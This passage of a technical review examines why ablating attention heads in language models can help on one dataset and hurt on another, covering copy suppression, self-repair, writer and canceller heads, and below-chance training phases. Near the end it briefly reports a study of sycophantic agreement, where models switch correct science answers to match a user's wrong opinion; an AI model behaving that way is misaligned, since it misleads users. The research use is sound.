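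How much the heads help also varies among prompts that state a falsehood. The heads can make "Google" less likely, but another part of the model must supply "Apple". In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the factual answer appears in the subject's name, as "Microsoft" does in "Microsoft Office". With ten times the normal attention, GPT-2 gave the factual answer on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the rest. On 45% of the rest, it gave neither the factual answer nor the false one.

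Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found similar differences when they changed the wording. They first discovered that GPT-2 did not know the relevant fact in almost half of the original prompts, so they selected a new set of 6,098. They then multiplied the attention of the same two heads by five, which they call ablation although it strengthens the heads. The table shows the number of factual and copied answers before and after.

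| Prompt | Factual before | Factual after | Copied before | Copied after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begins "Redefine:" | 304 | 2,722 | 5,794 | 3,177 |
| Begins "Validate:" | 380 | 2,888 | 5,676 | 2,870 |
| Begins "Review:" | 116 | 1,824 | 5,986 | 4,093 |
| Ends in a question | 2,158 | 2,751 | 2,171 | 175 |

In the last row, the second sentence is a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?". Dotsinski and colleagues report that factual answers rose from 49.8% to 94.02%, but the second figure leaves out about 1,400 prompts on which the strengthened model gave neither the factual nor the copied answer. Counting all 4,329 prompts, factual answers rose from 49.8% to 63.5%. Strengthening the heads eliminated most of the copying, but the model switched to the factual answer on only some of those prompts.

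The effect also depended heavily on subject matter. After the heads were strengthened, factual answers outnumbered copied ones in only three categories: cars, computers and telecommunications, which contain many products named after their makers. On a second dataset, copied answers increased for prompts about people and society, but that dataset had only 228 prompts in total, so the increase may be chance. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, strengthening the two heads that most promoted the factual answer raised factual answers only from 15% to 22%. The method may have missed the relevant heads in that model, or the function may be spread over many heads.

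These differences are mostly in the size of the effect. In GPT-2, Campregher and colleagues found that the main heads favouring the fact or the false answer contributed more in some categories than in others, but none switched to favouring the other. In Pythia 6.9B, however, head L24H5 favoured the false answer when the answer was a location and the fact when the answer was a language. Its average contribution to the difference between the two logits across the whole dataset was only 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78, so a search based on averages would have missed it.

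The function of head L24H5 may change with the task, but a constant function could produce the same pattern. Campregher and colleagues found that the words most strongly encoded in its weights relate almost entirely to English-speaking Commonwealth countries. A head that always promoted such words would favour whichever answer was more closely linked to those countries, whether or not it was true. They did not test this idea, but one could do so by swapping the true and false answers within each category and checking whether the head promotes the same words or the true answers.

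### Copying false demonstrations

Heads that promote copied tokens should show the opposite pattern. If a head raises a copied token's logit by $s$, the average log-probability of the right answer changes by about $s(q-p)$, where $q$ is how often the copied token is right and $p$ is the probability the model assigns to it. The head therefore helps when $q$ is greater than $p$.

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, studied such heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They gave the model a series of labelled examples and asked it to label a new one. They labelled the examples correctly in some prompts and systematically swapped the labels in others, for instance by marking every positive review negative. With 40 examples, the wrong labels reduced accuracy by 28 percentage points on average.

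They looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new one, and chose the five that did this most strongly on a toy task of sorting words into plants, sports and animals. On wrongly labelled prompts from this task, the five heads raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5 more than the right label's. For random sets of five heads, this difference averaged −0.04.

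Halawi and colleagues used the name "false induction heads" for heads that copy labels from similar examples in the prompt. The name comes from induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by copying what came next the last time. "False" describes the prompts more than the heads, because the same heads will copy correct labels when the examples are correct.

Zeroing the five heads reduced the gap in accuracy between correctly and wrongly labelled prompts by 38.9% on average over 14 datasets. Little of this reduction seems to come from the model getting worse with correct labels, since accuracy with correct labels fell by only 1.26 points on average. That accuracy fell by 6.0 points on Ethos (hate speech) but rose by 2.3 points on Financial PhraseBank (financial news).

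In a broader experiment on GPT-J, zeroing all the attention heads after layer 16 raised accuracy with wrong labels from 37.4% to 47.6% and lowered accuracy with correct labels from 65.5% to 64.5%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 to 1.5 points. The rise is clearly real, but the fall is too small to distinguish from zero, so these figures don't establish a sign reversal. The heads do clear harm when the labels are wrong and, on average, at most a little good when they are right, possibly because GPT-J can often find the right label without copying it. In the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, zeroing the late heads did not produce the same gain, and accuracy with wrong labels stayed about the same (45.2% before, 44.4% after).

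### Self-repair

Copy suppression also changes the measured effect of ablating other heads. In the Mary and John task, L10H7 lowers the logit of "Mary" because the Name Mover Heads predict it. If we ablate those heads, L10H7 attends less to "Mary" and suppresses it less. The logit of "Mary" then recovers somewhat, so the ablation looks less damaging than it was.

McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the self-repair in this task comes from copy suppression. They ablated the Name Mover Heads in layer 9 and recorded the change in every later head's direct contribution to the logit difference. L10H7 and L11H10 accounted for 39% of the total change. Much of the rest came from backup heads. When the Name Mover Heads stop copying the names, these backup heads attend more to the names and copy them instead.

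In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), ablating three Name Mover Heads reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues held the backup heads at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, for a total drop of about 0.85 instead of 0.28. Ablating the Name Mover Heads and the backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

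It is tempting to think of these later components as spare parts that switch on when something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they are already active in the intact model. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict. They varied the signal in these neurons by a factor $\lambda$, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 substitutes the signal for the opposite verdict. They then measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the right verdict, and found that it followed a straight line:

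$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on those neurons, and $\gamma_r$ is the slope. Of the 81 later components that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. They call a component with a negative slope a counterweight because it counteracts the earlier neurons. Weakening those neurons weakens the opposition in proportion, with no sudden change of behaviour. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the contributions at values in between fairly well ($R^2$ from 0.65 to 0.91).

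A counterweight is a more general version of L10H7. It opposes what the earlier components favour, so it tends to hurt when they are right and help when they are wrong. One neuron in Gemma 2 9B contributed −2.1 to the right verdict in the intact model and +3.9 at the other end of the range of signals tested, which extended well beyond normal values. In the Mary and John task, seven of the ten later heads the intervention could reach followed the straight line, and all were counterweights. The other three didn't follow it, and the larger models were tested only on true-or-false judgements, so there may be other kinds of self-repair.

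Suppose a head contributes $d$ to the metric directly, and later components recover an amount $r$ after we ablate it. The ablation effect is $-d + r$. If the head contributes 1.0 on each of two datasets, and later components recover 0.2 on the first and 0.95 on the second, the effects are −0.8 and −0.05. The head's direct contribution is the same on both datasets, but its ablation effect on the second may be indistinguishable from zero.

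Self-repair could reverse the sign of an ablation's effect only if later components recovered more than the head contributed. In the experiment by Gong and colleagues, the logit difference still fell, so the recovery was incomplete. Reduced copy suppression can also offset a helpful ablation. If a head copies a wrong token, ablating it helps, but L10H7 then suppresses that token less, which removes some of the benefit. Self-repair therefore explains an effect that vanishes on one dataset better than one that clearly reverses.

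Negative heads can compensate for each other too. Once L10H7 has lowered a token's logit, L11H10 suppresses that token less, so ablating L10H7 alone often makes L11H10 suppress it more. An experiment on copy suppression should ablate both heads together, as Ortu and colleagues did, as well as separately.

Researchers can check whether self-repair causes a reversal by repeating the ablation with all later components held at their outputs from the intact run. If the head's direct effect has the same sign on both datasets and only the full effect reverses, the later components' response causes the reversal. If the direct effect also reverses, researchers can then check which tokens the head raises or lowers on each dataset and how often those tokens are correct.

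## Heads whose role changes with the task

L10H7 lowers the logit of whatever copied token it attends to, and whether this helps depends on how often that token is correct. The effect of removing a head can also reverse because the head produces a different output on the second dataset. Its weights are the same, but the new input changes what it reads and therefore what it outputs.

If we leave out the normalisation steps, a head adds this vector to the residual stream at the last position:

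$$o = \sum_j a_j W x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $a_j$ is the share of the head's attention on that position, and $W$ is a matrix fixed after training. The head's direct contribution to the logit difference is $u \cdot o$, where $u$ is the direction that raises the right token's logit above the wrong token's. With copy suppression, the contribution changes sign because the right token, and therefore $u$, changes. But the head may also attend to different positions (a change in $a_j$), or the content at those positions may differ (a change in $x_j$).

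Suppose one position would contribute +1.0 to the logit difference if it got all of the head's attention, and another would contribute −2.0. With attention of 0.8 and 0.2, the head contributes 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4. With attention of 0.4 and 0.6, it contributes 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8. The head now lowers the right answer's logit relative to the wrong answer's, even though the right answer is the same.

Some heads perform quite different tasks. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* used purpose-built datasets to confirm that L10H2 in GPT-2 small both copies digits and helps predict the random-looking strings at the end of web addresses. Kadem and Zheng point out that ablating such a head disrupts all of its functions at once. Both of L10H2's functions are useful, though, so a head can perform different tasks without its effect changing from helpful to harmful.

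### Writers and cancellers

Wang (not the lead author of the Mary and John study) looked for opposing heads among the function-vector heads of Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. Function-vector heads carry information about a task from the worked examples in a prompt to the point where the model answers. Researchers usually choose these heads by the size of their effect, which Wang argues lumps together heads that push in opposite directions.

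Each prompt contains four examples and a query. An example is two digits from 0 to 7 followed by a label, A or B, which is determined by a hidden rule. In "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,", the label is A when the digits add up to more than 7, so the right answer for 6,3 is A. This rule is part of what Wang calls the hierarchical task. The task's other rules depend on whether the first digit is above 3, whether the second digit is above 3, and whether the two are equal. In the modular task, the label depends on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, with one divisor per prompt. The metric is the logit difference between the right and wrong labels.

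Wang assigned roles to the heads in three steps:

1. On 192 discovery prompts, estimate how much each head's output directly favours the right label. Keep the heads whose average stands out from the averages obtained with shuffled labels, plus those with the largest averages.
2. Build 200 pairs of prompts that end in the same query but follow different rules. Patch each remaining head's output from one prompt into the other, holding later components fixed so that only its direct effect on the output counts.
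3. Divide this direct effect by the full difference between the two prompts. A head that accounts for at least 5% of the difference in the direction of the right label is a writer. One that accounts for at least 5% in the other direction is a canceller.

Wang then zeroed each group on 500 new prompts. The effects on the logit difference, in nats, were as follows.

| Task | Model | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed |
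|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 |
| Hierarchical | 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 |
| Hierarchical | 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 |
| Modular | 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 |
| Modular | 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 |
| Modular | 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 |

In the 410M model on the hierarchical task, eight writers and six cancellers almost exactly offset each other. A researcher who ablated all 14 together would have concluded that they did nothing.

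The signs in the table are expected, since Wang sorted the heads by the sign of their direct effect and tested them on prompts from the same generator. Wang also requires the joint effect to be smaller than the sum of the two separate effects' absolute values, but any two independent effects of opposite sign would meet that condition. Every joint effect in the table is within 0.1 nats of the signed sum, so the groups seem to act largely independently. The effects were about five times as large as those of control heads, but the control heads' estimated direct contributions were also only about a fifth as large.

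### The same heads on other tasks

The transfers are more informative because Wang kept the groups fixed and changed the task. Moving the groups between the two rule tasks did not change the signs of their effects. In all six transfers, removing the writers lowered the logit difference (by 0.26 to 0.79 nats) and removing the cancellers raised it (by 0.10 to 0.33 nats). Every confidence interval excluded zero.

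Wang then tested the 410M model's groups on two vocabulary tasks, where the prompt gives four word pairs and the model must complete a fifth. The pairs are antonyms in one task and countries with their capitals in the other. Each result is an average over 100 prompts.

| Heads removed | Change in the right antonym's logit | Change in the right capital's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical writers | −0.48 | −0.52 |
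| Modular writers | −0.33 | −0.59 |
| Hierarchical cancellers | −1.56 | +0.14 |
| Modular cancellers | +0.03 | +0.23 |

Both groups of cancellers still oppose the right answer on the capitals task, but on the antonyms task the hierarchical cancellers support it far more strongly than the writers do.

In the 410M model, the three modular cancellers must all be among the six hierarchical ones. Wang measured the overlap between the two groups as the number of shared heads divided by the number in at least one group, and found values from 0.43 to 0.60 across the three models. For groups of six and three, the only possible overlap in that range is 3/6. Removing the three shared heads barely changed the antonym score, while removing all six lowered it by 1.56. Either the other three heads support antonyms, or the six interact in a way that removing only the shared three doesn't reveal.

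Wang measured the effect on the rule tasks as a change in the difference between two labels, but on the vocabulary tasks as a change in the logit of the right word alone. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a fall of 1.56 in one logit could mean that the right antonym became much less likely, or that every word's logit fell. The change from +0.29 to −1.56 therefore isn't a sign reversal as defined earlier. The contrast between antonyms and capitals is better evidence, because the heads, the ablation and the readout are the same. If the +0.14 is distinguishable from zero, that contrast is a sign reversal, although a shift in all the logits could still have caused it. Measuring the right word against a fixed set of wrong words on both tasks would show whether it did.

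Wang also studied L11H4, the strongest canceller in the 410M model on both rule tasks. Almost all of this head's direct opposition to the right label comes from the positions of the example labels. Wang shuffled the content that the head received from different positions without changing its attention weights. This removed 82% of the opposition on the hierarchical task and 52% on the modular task, so the head's effect depends on the content at each position as well as on the attention weights.

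When Wang zeroed L11H4 alone, the correct antonym's logit fell by 0.069 (95% interval 0.028 to 0.109). The correct capital's logit changed by −0.005, with an interval that includes zero. L11H4 therefore seems to switch from opposing the correct answer to supporting it, but its effect on antonyms is less than a twentieth of the group's effect.

Wang suggests that L11H4 suppresses what the examples have demonstrated. As in copy suppression, the head would then do the same thing on every task, but with different effects. Suppression hurts on the rule tasks because the right label usually appears among the examples. It should help on antonyms, where the right word usually doesn't appear there and the suppressed words are wrong answers. But this explanation doesn't fit the measurements well, because the right word's logit fell when Wang removed the head. Suppressing other words raises the right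 word's probability without directly raising its logit.

Wang nevertheless rules out copy suppression for L11H4 because no single direction dominates its weights (the strongest accounts for 2.8% of their squared size). This test seems backwards to me.

A head that lowers the logit of whichever token it attends to must write in a different direction for each token, so copy suppression should spread the weights over many directions. A better test is the weight-based calculation that McDougall and colleagues did for L10H7.

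### Memory heads and context heads

In studies of false statements in prompts, the right answer stays fixed. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) divided influential heads into memory heads, which promote the fact the model learned in training, and context heads, which promote the answer stated in the prompt. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested whether these roles are stable in Gemma, a small open model from Google. They used one set of prompts in which a single sentence named the wrong capital for a country, and another in which a coherent paragraph supported the wrong capital. The researchers zeroed heads one at a time and measured how much each answer's probability changed.

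| Head | False answer, after a sentence | False answer, after a paragraph | True answer, after a sentence | True answer, after a paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L8H0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| L15H6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| L9H3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| L13H5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

These are the four heads whose removal most increased the false answer when a single sentence stated it. When a paragraph stated it, removing two of them reduced the false answer instead. L9H3 normally suppresses the false answer after a single sentence and promotes it after a paragraph. Choosing the top four on the single-sentence prompts may have inflated the effects there, but it can't explain effects as large as −0.17 and −0.13 in the opposite direction after a paragraph.

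A change in which answer counts as correct can't explain this reversal either, so it is a better candidate for a changing role than the antonym result. But the two conditions still differ in several ways, including that the paragraph is longer and the model favours the false answer more strongly after it. Length alone can matter a great deal. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) inserted unrelated prose about plant cells between a false statement and the question. Adding 128 tokens of this prose increased how often Pythia 2.8B gave the false answer from 29% to 93%, but the same padding made the false answer less likely in several Qwen3 and Ministral models. Repeating the ablation of L9H3 with a paragraph of irrelevant text would show whether the head responds to the supporting evidence or just to the length.

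### Heads that track nesting

We can see changes in what a head reads more directly in very small models. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 transformers with one to three layers to label strings of parentheses true or false. The true strings in training were properly nested, like "(())()", and the false ones had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a model could get every training string right either by counting or by checking the nesting. The test used a new kind of string, such as "))((", with equal numbers but bad nesting. A model that counts labels these strings true, while one that checks the nesting labels them false, which the researchers scored as correct.

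A string is badly nested if, at any point, it has had more closing than opening parentheses. Some models have attention heads that track where this happens. From the end of the string, violation-detecting heads attend more to positions where closings outnumber openings so far. Sign-matching heads do this only if closings outnumber openings in the whole string, and otherwise attend more to the other positions.

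Every unfamiliar string ends with equal numbers, so a sign-matching head should attend to the positions without a violation. But 25% of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently attended more to the violations on unfamiliar ones. None of the violation-detecting heads made the opposite switch.

Models with either kind of head were more likely to follow the nesting rule. To test whether the attention patterns caused this, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Accuracy on the unfamiliar strings fell in models with violation-detecting heads, as one would expect if those heads supported the rule, but rose in models with sign-matching heads. So the sign-matching pattern was suppressing the nesting rule, even though models with that pattern were more likely to follow it. Changing one head at a time had weaker effects in the same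 directions.

On familiar strings, flattening the attention lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average. Across models, the effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated (ρ = 0.24). One explanation from Li, Kaufmann and colleagues is that the models have backup circuits that make up for the damage on familiar strings but fail on unfamiliar ones. Accuracy on familiar strings was also at least 99% before the intervention, which left almost no room for improvement and would weaken any correlation.

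The rise is also hard to interpret because the correct label for every unfamiliar string is "false". Anything that pushes a model towards "false" therefore raises accuracy, whether or not it affects how the model handles nesting. Such a push could be too small to change the model's confident answers on familiar strings.

The result also depends on the strings used to classify the heads. The rise in accuracy appears in models whose heads are sign-matching on unfamiliar strings. When Li, Kaufmann and colleagues classified heads by their attention on familiar strings, ablation tended to lower accuracy on unfamiliar strings for both kinds of head. They also studied 79 models that turn English statements into questions, and ablating the heads that attend to the main auxiliary verb had almost no effect. They describe the suppression in the parentheses models as proof that such cases exist, not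 as a general rule.

### Roles that depend on other heads

A head's role can change even when the data stay the same. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) multiplied the output of each head in a model by its own gate, a number between 0 (fully ablated) and 1 (unchanged). It then tuned all the gates together to make the correct text as probable as possible, without changing the model's weights.

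A gate near 1 could mean that the head is useful or that it makes no difference. To distinguish these cases, the method tunes the gates twice more from the same starting point, once with slight pressure towards 1 and once towards 0. A head is facilitating if its gate stays high despite the pressure towards 0, and interfering if its gate stays low despite the pressure towards 1. If the gate follows the pressure in both runs, the head is irrelevant.

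They repeated the procedure with 10 random seeds for each of four Llama 3 models and three kinds of task. On syntax questions, 72.1% of the heads in the 1-billion-parameter model scored as facilitating in at least one fit, and 57.2% scored as interfering in at least one. These figures add to 129.3%, so at least 29.3% of the heads received both labels. Only 1.2% were facilitating in all 10 fits, and 0.2% interfering. Roles were more stable on mathematics, where 38.3% of the same model's heads were facilitating every time.

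Nam and colleagues conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. For example, two heads might promote the same word, and either one alone improves the prediction, but together they make the model overconfident. One fit could then keep the first head and close the second, while another does the reverse. Li, Chen and Tong found a related effect with ordinary ablation. Zeroing their top three heads raised the average probability of the true answer after a misleading paragraph from 0.03 to 0.24, but zeroing the top ten raised it only to 0.14, even though zeroing each of the ten alone had helped.

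The gating results suggest how a change of dataset could reverse the effect of ablating a head. New inputs change the output of every other head, which may have much the same effect as opening some gates and closing others. However, the results don't show that a head's ablation effect is unstable in the intact model, where all the gates are at 1.

### Comparing what a head reads and writes

To tell a changing role from a constant function with a changing payoff, researchers can examine what the head does on each dataset before asking whether it helps:

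1. Sort the earlier positions into kinds, such as example answers, punctuation and the query, and compare how much attention the head gives to each kind. Wang did this for the writers and cancellers. In the 410M model on the hierarchical task, writers gave 46% of their attention to example labels and 4% to punctuation and spaces, compared with 33% and 15% for cancellers.
2. List the tokens whose logits the head directly raises and lowers the most, regardless of which token is correct.
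3. Where prompts from the two datasets can be matched position by position, run the head with its attention weights from one and the content from the other. If the sign of its contribution follows the attention weights, the change is in where the head reads. If it follows the content, the change is in what the head finds there.

It isn't always obvious what counts as the same function. L10H7 writes one vector when it suppresses "love" and another when it suppresses "Mary", but we call this one function because the relation between the token it reads and the token it lowers is the same. Since a head's weights are the same on both datasets, some description will always cover its behaviour on both. A description is useful here only if we can use it to predict in advance what the head will read and write on the second dataset.

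This also limits what we can learn by comparing output vectors. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measures how far a head's output on a task departs from its expected output on general text, and ranks heads by the size of the departure. One could also compare the directions of the departures on two datasets, since size alone doesn't reveal a change of role. If a head always writes roughly the same thing, similar directions would suggest that the same output helps on one dataset and hurts on the other. But this comparison would be misleading for a head like L10H7, whose output direction changes with each word it suppresses even though its function is constant.

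The heads to examine for Wang's antonym result are the three hierarchical cancellers that the modular group lacks. If they lower the logits of the example answers on every task, they do the same thing throughout, and only whether it helps depends on the task. If they directly raise the correct antonym's logit but lower the correct label's logit on the rule tasks, their role changes with the task.

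## Reversals that come from how well the model did before the intervention

An ablation can also help on one dataset and hurt on another because the model was mostly wrong on the first and mostly right on the second. Suppose a component carries information that the model uses to choose between two answers. Destroying that information improves the score if the model was using it badly and lowers the score if the model was using it well. In the simplest case, we can predict the sign of the effect from the starting score alone.

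### Moving towards the neutral value

Let $b$ be the score before the intervention. Let $m_0$ be the neutral value, which is what the metric reads when the model has no information about the answer. For a logit difference, $m_0$ is zero, provided the model has no general preference for one of the two tokens. For accuracy on a choice between two answers, it is 50%. If an intervention moves the score a fraction $k$ of the way from $b$ to $m_0$, the effect is

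$$E = k(m_0 - b)$$

When the intervention destroys all the information, $k$ is 1 and the effect is $b - m_0$. A smaller positive $k$ shrinks the effect but can't change its sign. With $k = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, a dataset starting at a logit difference of +3.0 has an effect of −1.5, and one starting at −1.0 has an effect of +0.5.

A model that scores well below chance must have relevant information and be using it the wrong way round. For example, a model that gets 30% on a two-way choice would get 70% if we swapped all its answers.

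### The below-chance period in training

Pythia models go through such a phase on the Mary and John task. Dahiya and Blondin found that Pythia 160M does worst at step 2,000 of 143,000, when it ranks the right name above the other on only 31.7% of prompts. The dip also appeared in all nine other training runs they examined, which differed in random seed, data order or initial weights. Meanwhile, the model got better at predicting text in general, with its average loss on a fixed sample falling from 3.73 nats at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

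At this stage, the model gives the repeated name (such as "John") an average probability of only 2.4%, and the right name 1.2%. On almost 99% of prompts, its top prediction is neither name.

Dahiya and Blondin attribute the dip to heads that copy the repeated name, which develop before L8H9, the head that later suppresses it. When they replaced the outputs of 21 copying heads with averages from prompts without a repeated name, the logit difference rose by 0.804. At step 2,000, L8H9 gave under 1% of its attention to the second "John", compared with 93% at the end of training. Putting its final weights into the early model raised the logit difference from −0.753 to +0.849. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 raised the difference only to −0.535, so the early and final heads differed in more than the size of their outputs.

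The main experiment replaced the residual stream at the second "John", in layers 3 to 5, with its value from a prompt in which a third name, such as Alice, took that place. This moved the logit difference from −0.753 to +0.200 at step 2,000, and from +3.790 to −0.333 at the end of training. The formula with $k = 1$ predicts that both scores end at zero. Both went slightly past zero, which the formula doesn't explain, but they ended close to it despite very different starting points.

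Dahiya and Blondin also edited the prompt, replacing the second "John" with a third name. Nothing in the edited prompt marks either original name as the right answer, so this measures the neutral value fairly directly. At step 2,000, the edit raised accuracy on 800 prompts from 30.9% to 50.4%, almost exactly chance. In the nine additional runs, it raised the average logit difference at the lowest point from −1.03 to +0.05.

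### Lost information or inserted content

A patch removes one state and inserts another, and either change could affect the score. The state for "Alice" might have affected it by giving later heads a different name to copy. Dahiya and Blondin therefore repeated the experiment with random vectors, drawing a new one for each prompt and layer and scaling it to the length of the state it replaced. The logit difference became +0.167 at step 2,000 and −0.336 at the end of training, almost the same as with the patch.

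The random vectors contain no name, so inserting a particular name can't explain their effect. The state for "Alice" comes from an ordinary sentence and had the same effect, which suggests that the damage doesn't come from giving later layers inputs they never normally receive. The two replacements have little in common except that both remove the original state, so the loss of that state is the most likely cause.

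The experiment doesn't show which information in the state mattered. Dahiya and Blondin tested one candidate, a direction in the residual stream that separates repeated names from unrepeated ones. As they subtracted larger multiples of this direction, accuracy fell from 31.7% to 23.0%. If the early model were misusing the information in it, accuracy should have risen towards 50%.

The model may not use this information even though a researcher can read it. In *Detection Without Suppression*, a workshop paper on the same dip, a simple classifier could tell with 99% accuracy from the state at the second mention whether the name was a repeat, when the model chose the right name only 41% of the time. A similar classifier was about 89% accurate even on a network with random weights.

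### Positions where the sign stays the same

Dahiya and Blondin also inserted random vectors at three other positions. In the table below, each final score is the starting score (−0.753 or +3.790) plus the effect.

| Position replaced | Effect at step 2,000 | Effect at end | Final score at step 2,000 | Final score at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" | +0.920 | −4.126 | +0.167 | −0.336 |
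| First "John" | +2.152 | +2.079 | +1.399 | +5.869 |
| "Mary" | −3.536 | −9.063 | −4.289 | −5.273 |
| Word after the first "John" | −0.815 | −4.450 | −1.568 | −0.660 |

Only the effect of replacing the second "John" changes sign. Replacing the first "John" probably makes that name harder to copy, which favours "Mary" however well the model was doing. Replacing "Mary" removes the only mention of the right answer, so it hurts both times. Both of these replacements remove support for one name, so they don't leave the model neutral between the two. The word after the first "John" is harder to explain, because replacing it at step 2,000 moved the score further from zero.

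The formula is useful only when there is an independent reason to expect a particular final score, such as the result of the edited prompts. If we defined $m_0$ as whatever score the rest of the model produces after the intervention, the formula would always be true but would predict nothing.

Results from other models and tasks are also mixed. In OLMo-1B, an open model from a different family, replacing the state at the second mention early in training raised the logit difference by 0.045 from a starting value of −0.220. The change was in the expected direction but moved the score only about a fifth of the way to zero. On a subject-verb agreement task, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the state at a distracting noun between the subject and the verb. The effect was +0.020 early in training and +0.022 at the end, as we might expect if the noun is a distraction throughout training.

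In a third task, the model completes text such as "The war lasted from the year 1723 to the year 17" with a plausible end date. The score is the probability of later years minus the probability of the rest. In Pythia 410M, replacing the state at "23" with one from a different year raised the score by 0.097 at step 1,000 and lowered it by 0.667 at the end of training. But the model was already right on 55.3% of prompts at step 1,000. This may still fit the formula, which concerns the average score, because the average can be negative even if most prompts have positive scores.

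### From checkpoints to datasets

The reversal in Pythia is between two checkpoints, but the formula doesn't depend on training and could also apply to two datasets. This kind of reversal requires one starting score below neutral and one above, and a single trained model can be below chance on one dataset and above chance on another. The intervention must also remove the information the model uses on both datasets.

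*Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024) tests CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, on telling land birds from water birds in pictures where the background can be misleading. CLIP averaged 90.41% accuracy, but only 35.67% on the worst combination of bird and background. Removing the direction for each picture's background from CLIP's image representation lowered the average to 87.55% and raised the worst combination's accuracy to 55.45%.

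In a second version of CLIP, removing the misleading cue raised accuracy on the worst group from 36.14% to 75.23%, far above chance, presumably because the model could still use the bird itself. The score after such a removal depends on the remaining cues, so it may be well above chance.

The false demonstrations from Halawi and colleagues fit the formula less well. Removing GPT-J's late attention heads left more than half of the accuracy gap between correct and wrong labels. If those heads carried all the information from the example labels, removing them should have closed the gap.

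Sometimes the way researchers choose prompts guarantees that any effects of an intervention on two datasets will have opposite signs. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how a user's stated opinion changes a model's answers to four-choice science questions. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without an opinion and incorrectly when the user endorsed a particular wrong answer. Accuracy therefore starts at 100% on the prompts without an opinion and 0% on the prompts with one, so an intervention can only lower the first accuracy and only raise the second.

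The sizes of the changes are still informative. An intervention that destroyed all information about the answer would bring both accuracies to about 25%. When Chen and colleagues ablated a few early heads in Llama 3.1 8B that carry the user's opinion, accuracy rose substantially on the prompts with an opinion and fell only slightly on those without one. The sizes of these changes are good evidence that the heads matter more for the opinion than for the facts, but their opposite signs don't strengthen that evidence.

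Starting performance doesn't readily explain the negation result in GPT-2 either. An NES of zero is neutral, and on xNot360 the ablation moved the score less than 1% of the way to zero. On the templates the ablation raised NES, which would be a move towards zero only if the average started out negative.

### When removing heads raises accuracy

Removing a few heads can improve a model that is doing well, although the formula predicts that destroying information should hurt it. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, looked for such heads in three language models with about 3 billion parameters each. (This is not the Nguyen who led the xNot360 paper.) For each model and task, they zeroed every head separately on a discovery set, kept the ten best candidates, and tried every combination of up to three. They then tested the best combination on new questions.

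Accuracy rose in all 12 pairs of model and task. The largest gain was SmolLM3's on arithmetic, from 70.40% to 83.50% on 1,000 held-out problems. That gain is far too large to be chance, and the separate test set rules out inflation from choosing the best of many combinations. Some of the other gains are less certain. SmolLM3 gained 1.6 points on a programming benchmark, a net eight problems out of 500, which is distinguishable from zero only if the ablation changed the outcome on no more than 16 problems.

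Guessing would solve very few arithmetic problems, so losing information can't explain a rise in accuracy from 70% to 84%. The removed heads must have been causing errors on problems the rest of the model could solve.

Larger ablations eventually have the effect the formula predicts. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing a few heads raised accuracy, but accuracy collapsed after 100 to 400 heads were zeroed, depending on the model, the task and how the researchers ranked the heads. Beyond that point, the ablations turned correct predictions into incorrect ones and produced no new correct ones.

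Some gains may come from a change in the model's bias toward one answer. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) describes removing the six heads that contributed most to a classifier's correct "yes" answers. The classifier lost 257 correct "yes" answers and gained 50 correct "no" answers, as would happen if it had become less likely to answer "yes" regardless of the question. The same ablation could therefore help on a dataset where most correct answers are "no" and hurt where most are "yes". One of the four tasks in the study by Nguyen and colleagues uses yes-or-no questions, and the gains on it were only 2.1 to 2.5 points, so such a shift could explain them.

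Nguyen and colleagues don't report whether the removals that made SmolLM3 better at arithmetic also made it worse at other tasks, such as reading comprehension or programming. We therefore can't yet call the result a sign reversal.

They do prove that a reversal can occur in a simplified attention model with three heads and two tasks. The inputs $U$, $V$ and $W$ are each +1 or −1 at random. With convenient numbers, the tasks are:

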